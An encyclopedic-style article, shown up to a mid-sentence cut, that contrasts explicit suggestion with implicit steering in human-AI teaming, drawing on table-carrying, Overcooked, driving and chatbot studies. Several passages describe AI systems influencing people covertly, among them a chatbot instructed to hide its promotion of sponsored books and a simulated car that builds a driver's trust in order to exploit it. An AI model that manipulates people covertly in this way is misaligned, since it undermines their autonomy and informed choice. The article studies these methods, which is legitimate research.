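# Explicit suggestion versus implicit behavioral steering of human teammates

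## When a machine teammate knows a better way than its human partner

Explicit suggestion and implicit behavioral steering are two ways a machine can get a person to change how the two of them do a shared task. In explicit suggestion, the machine openly proposes an action or a plan. In implicit steering, it leaves its aim unstated and chooses its own moves so that the person chooses differently. Roboticists and AI researchers study both as part of human-machine teaming, which aims to build robots and software agents that work with people toward a common goal. A machine teammate here shares both the task and the payoff with a person, so both receive whatever score the pair earns.

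Much of the field's work is on machines that learn a person's habits and adapt to them. That works as long as the person's strategy, meaning their consistent way of doing the task, is a good one. Sometimes it isn't, and the machine's software has the information that shows why, such as where its camera points or which dish earns more. The machine then "knows" a better way only in the sense that it calculates a higher score for another strategy. Experiments on what the machine should do next repeatedly use two tasks, moving furniture and cooking soup.

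### Carrying a table through a door

In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) had people carry a table out of a room with HERB, a mobile robot that can grip and move things. The pair first had to turn the table, either clockwise, which left the robot facing the door, or counterclockwise, which left it facing back into the room. HERB's sensor points forward, so only the clockwise turn gave it a clear view of the exit. A newcomer has no particular reason to think about the sensor and may well prefer to turn the table counterclockwise.

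The researchers made that preference more likely by telling participants that the table started out slightly rotated counterclockwise, which made the worse end position look closer. They also excluded anyone who initially chose the robot's direction. Participants did the task on a web page, clicking a button to rotate the table one way or the other. If the robot chose the same direction, a video showed the table turning. Otherwise, the table stayed put and participants saw a notice of the disagreement. They never physically moved a table with a robot, which is a reason for some caution in applying the results to a workshop.

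The researchers also stipulated that the clockwise turn was better. In a later version of the task, described in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) set the planning software to count 20 points for finishing with the robot facing the door and 15 for finishing the other way. Participants could not check whether the robot's way was better.

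### Doing the wrong job in Overcooked

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplified the video game Overcooked to a small grid kitchen with two cooks. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points, and the aim is to serve as many as possible before time runs out. A player can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact", whose effect depends on what the player is facing.

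Suppose the person is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the machine faces a second pot that still needs an onion. The floor plan makes the person better placed to load onions and the machine better placed to deliver soup, so the person should go back for an onion and leave the soup to the machine. But the person seems about to pick up a dish. If the machine is programmed to assume an ideal partner, it will predict that the person will fetch the onion, and it will keep heading for its own dishes. Both cooks then go after the same soup, and the other pot stays unfinished.

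An alert player could work out the better division of labor there from the layout. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) changed the scoring so that the layout no longer revealed it. They doubled the value of tomato-only soups in one kitchen and of soups the human player delivered in another. A person who plays by the ordinary rules, under which every soup counts the same, then does the wrong job without knowing it. The kitchen is still a standard testbed, and Sheng and Paleja (2026) recently put two people and one machine in it together in *Beyond Partner Diversity*.

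### Why the machine cannot simply take over

If a robot and a person push a table in opposite directions with equal force, the table doesn't move. In the Overcooked layout Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a dish alone. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) write in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that "the human is not another actuator that the robot can control" (an actuator is a motor or other part that moves on command). If the robot could control the person's actions as well as its own, it would compute the best combination and carry it out. Instead, it can only estimate what the person will do and choose its own actions accordingly.

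When a machine and a person share a payoff, the machine's wrong prediction of the person's choice can hurt them both. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the machine plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it heads for a branch worth 8 points that requires a matching choice from the person. The person chooses differently, and the pair gets 1 point, the worst result available.

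Some machines could take over, though. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* that when a person directs a robot arm by joystick, only the arm's motion changes anything in the world, so a robot built purely to maximize task performance would ignore the joystick. Even the table robot can refuse to give way, which leaves the participant to turn the table clockwise or not move it. Designers hold back because of the effect on people. In pilot runs of the table task, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that several participants wanted to impose their own preference, and that people lost trust in a robot that never adapted and hesitated to work with it again.

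The machine has three options. One is to adapt to the person, which means turning the table counterclockwise and accepting 15 points, or fetching the onion that the person should have fetched. The machine calculates that adapting loses points, but its calculation may leave out something that matters. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of an Overcooked player who dislikes onions and only grabs tomatoes. An agent trained to play for points with partners who do the same still adds onions to the tomato soup, and the mixed soup earns no points.

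A machine teammate can propose a change, as HERB does in the later table experiments with the sentence "Let's rotate the table clockwise." An agent in the standard Overcooked kitchen can't do this because none of its six moves sends a message. Unless researchers add a way for it to use words, it has to adapt to the person or influence them indirectly.

The machine can also steer its partner by acting. The table robot keeps turning clockwise and waits for the person to follow. In the kitchen, the agent can set a plate on the counter beside someone who ought to be plating, or block the onions until the person goes for tomatoes. Sheng and Paleja train their agent to steer by giving it extra reward when the team's play shifts toward patterns that scored well before. Hong and colleagues warn that steering does harm when the agent has the wrong objective, because it pulls people away from what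 they were doing well.

### Policy, reward, discounting and belief

The machines in these experiments use training or planning to search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation the machine may meet. "Keep turning clockwise until the table is in position" is a policy. A reward is a number that the designers attach to an outcome, such as 20 for a soup.

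Designers usually give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total becomes R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) and so on, where R(t) is the reward at step t. The table task with 20 and 15 points used γ = 0.9. Suppose the robot could finish immediately in the worse position for 15 points. Holding out for the better position is worth 18 points if the person agrees to it after one wasted step, 16.2 after two and about 14.6 after three, so the robot should hold out for at most two steps.

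The outcome therefore depends on how soon the person will switch. To predict that, the machine needs a human model, a description of how its partner picks actions. The model in the table studies has one adjustable number, adaptability, which is the probability that a person whose direction clashes with the robot's will change to the robot's direction at the next step. It ranges from 0, for someone who never changes, to 1, for someone who changes straight away.

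The robot cannot know that number for a stranger in advance. What it has is a belief, a set of probabilities over the possible values, which it revises as the person acts. The table studies allowed five values: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Give each a probability of 0.2 to start with. Now the person sees the robot turn clockwise and goes on turning counterclockwise. A person with an adaptability of 0 would do that every time, a person at 0.25 three times in four, and a person at 1 never. Multiply each starting probability by the matching chance, rescale so that the total is 1 again, and the five probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The robot's average estimate of adaptability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. After a second refusal it is about 0.17, and more than half of the probability sits on "never changes". (The full calculation also tracks the table's position and the last few steps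 of play.)

A machine with a poor model of human behavior can misjudge its partner. In a pilot of the table task with 30 participants, Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that people react only to the most recent step. Sometimes the person and the robot switched directions at the same moment, like two pedestrians sidestepping each other. When the person then went back to their original direction, which the robot had just adopted, the program counted this as a sign of adaptability. This happened in 23% of the samples, and some participants were strongly dissatisfied. For the main experiment, the researchers assumed that people react to the last three steps.

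A cooking strategy has too many parts for one number to describe, so Carroll and colleagues learned their human model from recordings. They gathered about 16 two-person games per layout and trained a program to copy what players did in each situation, a technique called behavior cloning. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other repeatedly, until the researchers added a rule that makes a stuck clone move at random. A more serious limit is that clones, unlike real players, do not learn from their partner during the game. An agent that trains with a clone can learn to fit in with people, but not to make use of the way people adapt to it. Hong and colleagues get around this by having their agent infer a latent strategy, a short list of numbers that summarizes how the partner has been playing lately and can change during a game.

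### What researchers record

Performance is the easiest outcome to measure. In Overcooked it is the reward a pair collects in a fixed time, often 400 steps. In the table task it is the share of participants who finish with the robot facing the door. That share also measures successful influence, because it rises with every person who gives up their own direction. A team score can also stay the same when teammates divide the work differently. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played Overcooked with an AI leaned toward delivering dishes over loading onions, with no observable change in the score.

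Researchers usually measure trust with ratings. In the table studies, participants marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that "HERB is trustworthy." Other researchers infer trust from whether people accept an agent's advice, prefer that agent to another or feel satisfied with it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies and found well-established scales for trust but no widely accepted ones for these indirect measures, so two papers that both report satisfaction may have measured different things. Some surveys cover frustrations with the agent instead. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 Overcooked players rated, among other things, whether the agent had adapted to them and whether it had frequently got in their way.

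Autonomy, a person's control over their own choices, is harder to measure. The nearest established measure is the sense of agency, the experience of controlling events through one's own actions. In one test, people estimate the delay between their input and its effect, because those who caused the effect tend to judge the delay shorter than it was. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) instead uses a six-item questionnaire, citing doubts about whether such indirect tests predict how users fare. In the table study's ten-item questionnaire, the item closest to measuring autonomy is "HERB made me change my mind during the task"; no item covers whether the participant felt free to say no. A person could also feel in control while a machine quietly arranged their options, which limits what any questionnaire can reveal about steering.

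These measures can move in opposite directions because the score depends only on the outcome the pair reaches, while trust and the sense of agency also depend on how the pair got there. In the joystick task, reaching the better of two bottles earned 11 points and reaching the other earned 10, whether or not the robot overruled the person. Nikolaidis and colleagues had to add a penalty, at most 0.32 points a step, for pursuing a different bottle from the person's, because without it the best policy ignores the person. Among their 51 participants, the robot that ignored people scored highest but drew lower trust ratings than one that gave way to people who held to their own choice.

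Better performance can similarly come with a weaker sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), 24 people steered a robot arm toward objects while the system blended their joystick commands with its own. As the robot's share of control increased, task performance improved but participants' sense of agency weakened. A leading theory is that people lose the sense of agency when the result of an action differs from what they expected, and blending increases that difference. The system changed people's movements but not their goals, so the study offers only indirect evidence about influence on strategy.

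Team score and people's opinions of their AI partner need not conflict. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports an Overcooked experiment in which players' preferences between two AI partners mostly followed the team score. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports a study with 119 participants in which an agent that infers its partner's strategy outscored two other agents and earned higher trust ratings than one of them. That agent gained its points by adjusting to the person, whereas in the table task the extra points come only when the person gives up the direction they chose.

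## What separates explicit suggestion from implicit steering

An explicit suggestion is an open proposal, and it doesn't need to include reasons. One example is the robot HERB's "Let's rotate the table clockwise." Nikolaidis and colleagues call this a verbal command because it names the action. They also had the robot say "I think I know the best way of doing the task," which they call a state-conveying action. That sentence describes the robot without proposing a specific action, so strictly it isn't a suggestion, although the researchers expected people who heard it to give way more readily.

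Implicit steering differs from explicit suggestion in two ways. It uses task actions instead of words, and its aim is unstated instead of open. Task actions are moves within the job itself, such as turning the table, carrying a plate or standing in front of the onions. The two differences are easy to conflate, partly because researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" in different ways. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018), in *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication*, call communication explicit if it is deliberate and unambiguous, and implicit if the receiver has to work out the meaning from context. Under that definition, a pointing gesture or a buzz from a wearable device can be explicit without any words, as long as both sides already know what the signal means. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with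 Implicit Guidance Agent*, point out that an earlier team study used "implicit coordination" for anticipating what teammates need, which would count as explicit guidance under Nakahashi and Yamada's definitions.

### Channel and disclosure

Whether the machine uses words or task actions is a separate question from whether the person can tell what its goal is. Together, the answers give four cases.

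| | Aim open to the person | Aim kept from the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | A robot proposes turning the table clockwise | A shopping chatbot promotes certain books under instructions to hide that it is doing so |
| **Task actions** | A robot hand swings wide so that an onlooker can see which object it is reaching for | A machine cook leaves a plate beside a teammate, who then plates the soup |

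Explicit suggestion covers only the top left cell. Implicit steering can fall anywhere in the bottom row, because a machine can leave its aim unstated and still make it easy to infer. Covert influence, whose aim stays hidden from the person, fills the right-hand column.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book with a chatbot's help after secretly marking a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. In one version, they instructed the chatbot to promote the sponsored books covertly. About 41% of participants picked one, against 27% when the chatbot only listed those books first and described them neutrally. Fewer than 15% reported any bias. The chatbot isn't a teammate, since the reader gains nothing from a sponsor's sale, but the study shows that influence can be hidden even when it is exerted through words.

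The exaggerated reach comes from *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014). A robot hand has to pick up a green object that sits near a red one. If it reaches straight for the green object, an onlooker can't tell at first which object it is heading for. If it bends away from the red object, the path is longer, but the onlooker can soon tell the target without being told.

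In a kitchen task studied by Hong and colleagues, soups count double if the person delivers them. The trained agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went off to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion and plated the soup. The agent had no way to disclose its aim, so "kept from the person" here means that the person didn't know the aim, not that anyone chose to hide it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) allows for this by treating covertness as a separate axis of manipulation from intent, incentives and harm, so that an influence can be covert without being intended or harmful.

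### What counts as influence

All four cases are ways of influencing someone, which calls for a definition of influence that doesn't depend on the channel. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give one that compares policies. Suppose a robot starts with policy A and its human partner with policy H. A new robot policy, B, is influential if it meets two conditions:

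- B has a higher expected total reward for the robot than A.
- When interacting with B, the person follows a policy different from H.

In the table task, A might be "turn whichever way the person turns," which earns 15 points with someone who prefers counterclockwise. B might be "keep trying to turn clockwise." If the person gives in after one wasted step, B earns 18 points after discounting and has changed the person's direction, so it meets both conditions. If the person never gives in, B earns nothing and doesn't change the person's direction.

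The definition applies only where the robot's results depend on what the person does and the person is willing to respond. It does not address whether the person benefits. Within a team, influence that raises the robot's score also raises the person's, at least by the designers' scoring, but outside a team it may leave the person worse off.

The formal conditions are looser than Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues' informal description, in which the robot's actions cause the change that raises its reward. The conditions would also cover a robot that scored higher only because it moved faster, if its partner happened to change habits at the same time. A working definition should restore the causal link by defining influence as a change in the person's strategy that the machine's behavior causes and that serves the machine's objective. Hong and colleagues checked for that link by pairing their agents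 with a scripted cook that always picks up onions, whatever the agents do. All the agents scored about the same, which suggests that the best agent's lead with real people came from changing what those people did.

"Policy" also has to be defined carefully. If a driver has always followed the rule "slow down when someone cuts in," then slowing down for a robot car is a new action under an old policy. Sagheb and colleagues nonetheless count a driver who switches from aggressive to defensive driving as influenced. That reading is more natural, and it judges influence by whether the person's strategy changes.

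They also separate influence by design from influence by action. Influence by design comes from features such as a robot's appearance, posture or apparent gender, which affect how willing people are to cooperate with it. Influence by action comes from what the robot does during the task. Steering is influence by action, and so is a spoken proposal if utterances count as actions, as they do in the table robot's planning software.

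### Legible motion, explanation, demonstration and adaptation

Legible motion, such as the curved reach, is one of several ideas that resemble suggestion or steering but have a different aim. It concerns what the person believes. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion legible if an observer can infer its goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. The curved reach is more legible than the straight one but less predictable.

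Their model of the observer uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal, given the movement so far, is proportional to the probability of that movement given the goal, multiplied by the goal's prior probability. Suppose the red and green objects start out equally likely, and a curve away from the red one is four times as likely when the hand is reaching for green as when it is reaching for red. Seeing that curve raises the observer's probability for green from 0.5 to 0.8. The calculation does not include what the observer does next.

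*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) compares these two properties with explicability. Behavior is explicable when it is one of the plans the person would have expected. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats all three as ways of handling the gap between what a person knows about a robot and the robot's actual model or plan. A robot can close that gap completely without changing what the person does.

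Legible motion becomes steering when the machine uses it to change the person's plan. Nakahashi and Yamada built an agent that does this in a maze game, where a person and the agent must trap one of two moving targets from both sides. People find it hard to judge which target the pair can catch. The agent's shortest route to either target starts along the same central path, so taking it doesn't show the person which target is better. The agent can reveal the better target by taking a detour instead. Nakahashi and Yamada concede that this is technically the same as showing the person the target on the screen, as another of their agents does. They argue that it feels different because people drop their old plan of their own accord.

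The third agent, called supportive, adapts to the person. Its planner assumes that the person's target stays the same whatever the agent does, so the agent can only work out that target and help. The implicit planner assumes that the person infers the agent's target from its moves and may switch. An adaptive machine can therefore raise the team's score without trying to change the person's mind.

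In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025) describe a robot that falls between adapting and steering. The robot and a person carry an object past an obstacle together, and the robot's controller penalizes the person's estimated uncertainty about which way the pair will go. It measures that uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one route is certain and highest when all routes are equally likely. The penalty shrinks as the two settle on a route, whichever one it is. Yang and Mavrogiannis contrast this with the table robot, which guides people to a strategy chosen in advance, and they object that a robot isn't always better equipped to lead.

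An explanation gives reasons. "My sensor can only see the door if we turn clockwise" would be an explanation, and adding "so let's turn clockwise" would make it an explicit suggestion with a reason attached. HERB's "I think I know the best way" is neither, because it claims there is a reason without giving it. In a demonstration, the machine does the task so that the person can learn how. The partner who picked up the plate took on the better task at that moment but could easily have finished the game without learning that soups they delivered were worth double.

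Transparency and opacity describe whether a robot's behavior reveals information about itself that its human partner lacks. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) uses the example of a person and a robot arm building a block tower. The arm may be "capable" (able to reach every block) or "confused" (able to reach only the small ones nearby). The person starts with a belief about which type it is and revises that belief after every move. The robot is transparent if the two types lead the person to different final beliefs, and opaque if they lead to the same one. A robot that never moves is fully opaque, since nothing the person does will expose its type. A "rationally opaque" robot hides its type from a partner who plays optimally but could be exposed by one who makes odd moves.

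Opacity differs from deception, in which a robot might first move toward the wrong object to plant a false belief. It also differs from covert steering, because a robot that reveals everything about its reach can still leave a plate on the counter for reasons its partner never learns. The concepts overlap when withholding information is useful, as it can be in short tasks, according to experiments by the same researchers.

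### Hard cases

The table robot belongs in the bottom left cell, though it is harder to classify than it looks. It influenced the participant through a task action, by continuing to turn clockwise while the table stayed still. The on-screen notice of the disagreement came from the experiment's interface and proposed nothing, but it showed the participant which way the robot was turning. The robot's immediate aim was therefore in the open, and only the reason, the view from the sensor, was missing. When Nikolaidis and colleagues compare that condition with verbal commands, they are mostly comparing moves with words, so the comparison provides little evidence about hidden aims.

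Hong and colleagues imagine a person chopping tomatoes for a salad when a robot could make the salad and the person would be better at plating. The robot might put a plate within easy reach or block the tomatoes by standing in front of them. Both are task actions with an unstated aim, but the plate adds an option and the blocking takes one away. The person will notice the obstruction but may take it for clumsiness. The obstruction has changed their strategy only if they keep plating after the robot moves, instead of going straight back to the tomatoes.

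In one of the driving simulations by Sagheb and colleagues, the software controlling a car lost points for collisions and for the human driver's speed, but gained none for reaching a lane. A driver who saw the car edge into a lane and took this for ordinary merging would have misread it. The car's aim was hidden even though its movements were visible, whereas a car that was really trying to merge could make the same movement without hiding its aim. The simulated car was not a teammate either, since participants earned points for making progress along the road. It influenced them less as they got used to it, and by the last of 36 encounters they gave way less than they had at the start.

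The last case is a true statement that leaves out the motive. Suppose a chatbot accurately remarks that a rival book starts slowly but doesn't mention that a sponsor's book does too. The recommendation is plain, but the person doesn't know why the chatbot made the remark. Salvi and colleagues found that this kind of selective emphasis was typical. When instructed to persuade but not instructed to hide it, the chatbots attached caveats or lukewarm language to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. The gap for outright fabrication in favor of sponsored books was only 3 points.

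HERB also leaves out its reason when it says "Let's rotate the table clockwise," but the suggestion isn't covert, because the reason is a better result for both partners. One participant even guessed that the robot "wanted to see the doorway." The chatbot leaves out a sponsor's interest, which a reader would want to allow for when weighing its advice. Leaving out a reason makes influence covert when that reason conflicts with the other person's interests. If the reason is shared, leaving it out only makes the suggestion less informative.

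Disclosing the motive doesn't guarantee that people will use the information. In another version of the experiment, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. About 56% still chose a promoted book, which was not significantly different from the 61% who did so without the warning or label.

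## How a machine steers a person through its own actions

A plate on the counter changes what a cook does only if the cook reacts to it. A machine that steers through its own moves therefore needs a prediction of the person's reaction to each move it might make. Sagheb and colleagues find that existing methods, however different they look, mostly come down to the same calculation:

1. Take the sequences of actions the machine could carry out over the next few steps.
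2. For each sequence, use a human model to predict what the person will do in response.
3. Work out what happens if both sets of actions go ahead, and add up the machine's reward along the way.
4. Carry out the sequence with the highest total.

In symbols, the machine looks for the action sequence *a* that maximizes R(*s*, *a*, g(*s*, *a*)), where *s* is the starting situation, R is the machine's total reward and g is the human model. The machine's actions affect the reward directly and also through g, because they change what the person does. Steering comes from this second effect, so designers don't have to program it in as a goal.

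The driving game from the previous section shows how this works. At each step, the car loses one point per unit of the human driver's speed, and it loses 10 points for a collision. Suppose the driver is moving at 8 units and the car plans five steps ahead. If the car stays in its lane, the model predicts that the driver will hold that speed, for a total of −40. If the car merges in front, the model predicts a speed of 8 for one step and 3 for the other four, for a total of −20, so the car merges.

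*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) contrasts this with "predict then plan", a routine that needs less computation. It predicts the person's future actions first and holds them fixed while the machine plans. In the example, that routine would predict 8 for the driver whatever the car did, so merging and staying would both score −40 and the car would have no reason to merge. Such a machine may still influence people by accident, but it cannot plan to do so.

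Many planners use receding-horizon planning, which redoes the calculation at every step so that a wrong prediction does limited damage. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses this method to have a robot steer people into situations where their next move will reveal their goals. The person's change of course helps the robot only through the information it yields.

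Everything hangs on g, the human model, and most of the literature uses one of two kinds.

### A follower who maximizes their own reward

One approach is to treat the person as a player with their own reward function, who sees what the machine is doing and picks the best reply. For each action sequence it considers, the machine first computes the person's best reply, then scores the result. Game theorists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game.

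Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied this approach to driving. They estimated the driver's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's behavior a reward that would make that behavior sensible. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the reward function as a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the edge of the road and to other cars, with weights that researchers fit to people's driving in a simulator.

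The resulting car merged in front of people to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. A driver would probably read the backing up as "after you", but the software only predicted that the other car would go, without representing the move as a message.

The follower model also shows that the machine can steer the person because the person has more to lose. In the driving game, the human driver lost 100 points for a collision and the car lost 10. When the car cuts in, it can rely on the driver to brake and open a gap, because avoiding a collision is worth far more to the driver than keeping their speed.

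The model is less useful for teammates, because if both share a payoff and the person already makes the best reply to everything, the machine has little left to steer. Hong and colleagues note that a perfectly rational partner who understood the task wouldn't need the plate on the counter. Steering a teammate helps when the person has missed something, which a perfect follower never does. A designer could instead give the follower a mistaken reward, such as one that counts all soups the same, but would have to know the mistake in advance.

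The model also amounts to letting the person see the robot's next several actions before choosing their own, as Sagheb and colleagues show. Real drivers can't do this, and a driver who isn't looking at the road won't respond to a merge at all. Sadigh describes a car that abandons the merge when it senses that the other driver is distracted.

### A strategy that shifts between encounters

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses a latent strategy instead of the person's reward function. The strategy is again a short list of numbers, but here it stays fixed during an encounter and may change before the next one, depending on what happened. In the paper's example, a commuter meets the same autonomous car every day. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, the commuter slows down that day and swerves around it the next.

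The machine never observes the other party's strategy. It has only its own record of each encounter: where it was, what it did and what reward it got. One neural network, the encoder, turns the record of the last encounter into a set of numbers, which serves as a guess at the strategy for the next. Another, the decoder, uses those numbers to predict the next situation and reward after each of the machine's actions. Training adjusts both networks until the predictions fit what happened. The numbers therefore come to represent whatever about the other party affects the machine's situations and rewards, and they needn't match anything the person would recognize as their strategy.

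The machine's policy takes in the situation and the guess, and training maximizes discounted reward over current and future encounters. Suppose braking hard earns the car 10 points today, but the driver avoids it from then on and it earns nothing more. Slowing gently earns 6 points at every encounter because the driver keeps following. With a discount of 0.9 per encounter, hard braking is ahead after one encounter, 10 to 6, but behind after two, 10 to 11.4, and in the long run slowing gently is worth 60. In the paper's example, the car "purposely establishes trust" with a speeding driver because a trusting driver is easier to slow, then uses that trust to slow them down near a construction zone.

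Xie and colleagues tested the method on machines only, in four simulated environments and with two robot arms playing air hockey. One arm aimed away from wherever the other had last blocked. The other arm learned this pattern and drew shots toward the spot it defended best. However, an opponent that changes its strategy by a fixed rule is much easier to steer than a person.

Later work loosened that assumption. *RILI* (2022) feeds the machine a longer history so that it can influence partners who change in different ways. One of its baselines, SILI, explicitly pushes the partner toward a strategy that stays constant. Sagheb and colleagues also allow the rule by which a person changes strategy to change. They did so after drivers in their own study gradually stopped yielding to the car.

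The simulated driver initially reacts to the car, but begins acting first once the car has cut in on more than three of the last six encounters. Over 100 encounters, a planner that allowed for this switch kept the simulated driver slower and had fewer collisions than one that treated each encounter as a separate game. So the planner anticipates the driver's growing resistance in order to keep its influence.

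### Learning to steer from recordings in which nobody steered

Both models need either a reward function for the person or a great many practice encounters. To avoid both requirements, Hong and colleagues trained their Overcooked agents in 2023 on recordings of people playing with each other. They used offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed set of past experience without trying anything out.

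The recordings contained no good examples of steering. People mostly did the next available job and seldom tried to change what their partner was doing. Nobody put a plate down to get a partner to pick it up, but the two actions did appear in separate games. In one, a player picked up a plate by mistake, realized they wanted onions and put the plate down on the counter. In another, a player who happened to have a plate beside them stopped what they were doing and plated the soup.

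Offline reinforcement learning can join the two, which the researchers call stitching, because it assigns each action in each situation a value that includes what tends to follow. If the partner's soup delivery is worth 40 points and usually comes ten steps after they find a plate beside them, then having the plate there is worth about 36 points with the study's discount factor of 0.99. Putting the plate there, one step earlier, is worth nearly as much, even though the player who did it in the recording gained nothing.

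An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't test its guesses, so it may overvalue an action nobody tried. The researchers used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare or absent in the recordings. The agent could still combine people's actions in new ways, but it had a reason to stay close to what they had done.

For the first experiment, they recorded 20 games under the ordinary rules, each 1,200 steps long. In five more games, one player earned a small reward for moving ingredients to the counters without the other player knowing, which produced a fair amount of confusion and a useful variety of situations. They then rescored the existing recordings under the double-points rules described earlier, so they didn't need new ones.

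Ten people played with the trained agents for 30 games of 400 steps per method in each kitchen. The comparison agents included one that copied the recorded players, one that copied only the ten best recordings, and one that had trained with a population of simulated partners. Offline reinforcement learning had the highest average reward on both the ordinary and new tasks. The copying agents were at a disadvantage because a copy can't do much better than the people it copies. The researchers also checked that the plate maneuver appeared nowhere in the recordings.

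The second experiment was about changing a partner's strategy for longer than a moment. The researchers recorded 20 more games in each of two kitchens where players could get in each other's way. One player knew that tomato soups were worth double, and the other knew only that they were missing something. The informed players tried to influence their partners, but most attempts went badly. The agent's encoder took the last four situations as input and produced eight numbers describing the partner. It learned to do this by predicting the partner's next move.

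With that estimate, the agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, and to stop once the partner seemed to be heading for tomatoes. When the same ten people played with it, it outscored every alternative, including a version of the air hockey method adapted to recordings and an agent that had the same history but wasn't separately trained to summarize the partner.

The researchers point out that reward in the last 100 steps of a game was much higher than in the first 100. That is weak evidence of steering, because every game starts with empty pots and players get better with practice. Their test with the scripted onion-picker, described earlier, is more convincing. Still, ten people is a small sample, and the results cover only reward, so they don't show whether anyone realized what the agent was doing.

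### Practicing on simulated partners

Recordings of people are expensive, so most recent work trains agents against simulated partners, but these usually don't adapt the way people do. To get around this, *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains in layers. It starts with simple partners that never adjust, trains a second set to adapt to those, freezes the second set, and trains the final agent against it.

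Their kitchen has three recipes, and a pair succeeds if both cooks work on the same one. The partners in the second set learned to hold back until they could tell what the other cook was making. The final agent learned to exploit this by committing to a recipe first, which it did in about 80% of episodes. In 84% of those, the partner took up the same recipe. When some partners could make only certain recipes, the agent would pick up one ingredient, wait to see how the partner reacted, and often switch recipes if the partner couldn't make the first one.

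In a study with 25 people, this agent and its human partner delivered a dish in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for the strongest rival method. Participants also rated it as more adaptive (4.42 versus 2.56), even though in simulation it had mainly learned to take the lead. Any recipe was acceptable in this kitchen, so the agent was only settling which of several equally good options the pair would use, and a person loses very little by going along with that.

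### Influence-Based Team Steering

With Influence-Based Team Steering, their May 2026 method, Sheng and Paleja aim to build an agent that recognizes how a team is working together and nudges it toward a better way. They train the agent in three stages, without human data.

The first stage builds five teams of simulated cooks. Rewarding them only for soup works badly in kitchens where a long chain of steps has to go right before the team earns any points. In Pipeline, a three-cook layout, standard training methods scored 63% to 68% lower than a simple hand-written routine of passing items down the line. So the researchers add a reward for influence.

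At each moment, the program finds the action that would most change where the cooks and objects are and who is holding what. It then checks whether a teammate takes that action within the next four steps. Two predictors estimate the chance of this. One uses only the current situation, and the other also uses what a particular cook has just done. If the second estimate is higher, that cook receives the difference as a reward.

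Suppose one of three cooks puts an onion on the counter. One teammate's estimated chance of following up rises from 30% to 50%, which counts as 0.20. The other's drops from 40% to 35%, which counts as zero because the formula ignores decreases. The cook's influence reward is the average, 0.10. Actual values are around a thousandth, so the researchers multiply them by 5 before adding them to the points for soup. They also add a small bonus for unusual actions, to keep the five teams from settling on the same routine.

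In Pipeline, a window of four steps scored about 32% better than a window of one step, which leaves a teammate no time to walk over. Lengthening the window to seven steps lowered the score by about as much, probably because the program was then crediting cooks for things their teammates would have done anyway.

Sheng and Paleja also tried the more obvious approach of giving cooks a bonus for handing items over. Average scores in three-cook Pipeline fell to 48.0, compared with 105.1 with no bonus and 155.5 with the influence reward. Some teams had found that they could collect the bonus repeatedly by passing an item back and forth.

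In the second stage, a small neural network learns to tell the five teams apart. It takes the last 20 steps of play, including each cook's position, direction, held item and action, and estimates the probability that each team produced them. When a new group plays, those probabilities measure how much the group resembles each of the five teams.

The third stage turns resemblance into a reward. Each reference team has a quality score between 0 and 1 based on how well it performed. The program multiplies each team's quality by the current resemblance to it and adds up the results. Ten steps later it does so again, and the agent earns the increase, if there is one. With three reference teams instead of five, the sums look like this:

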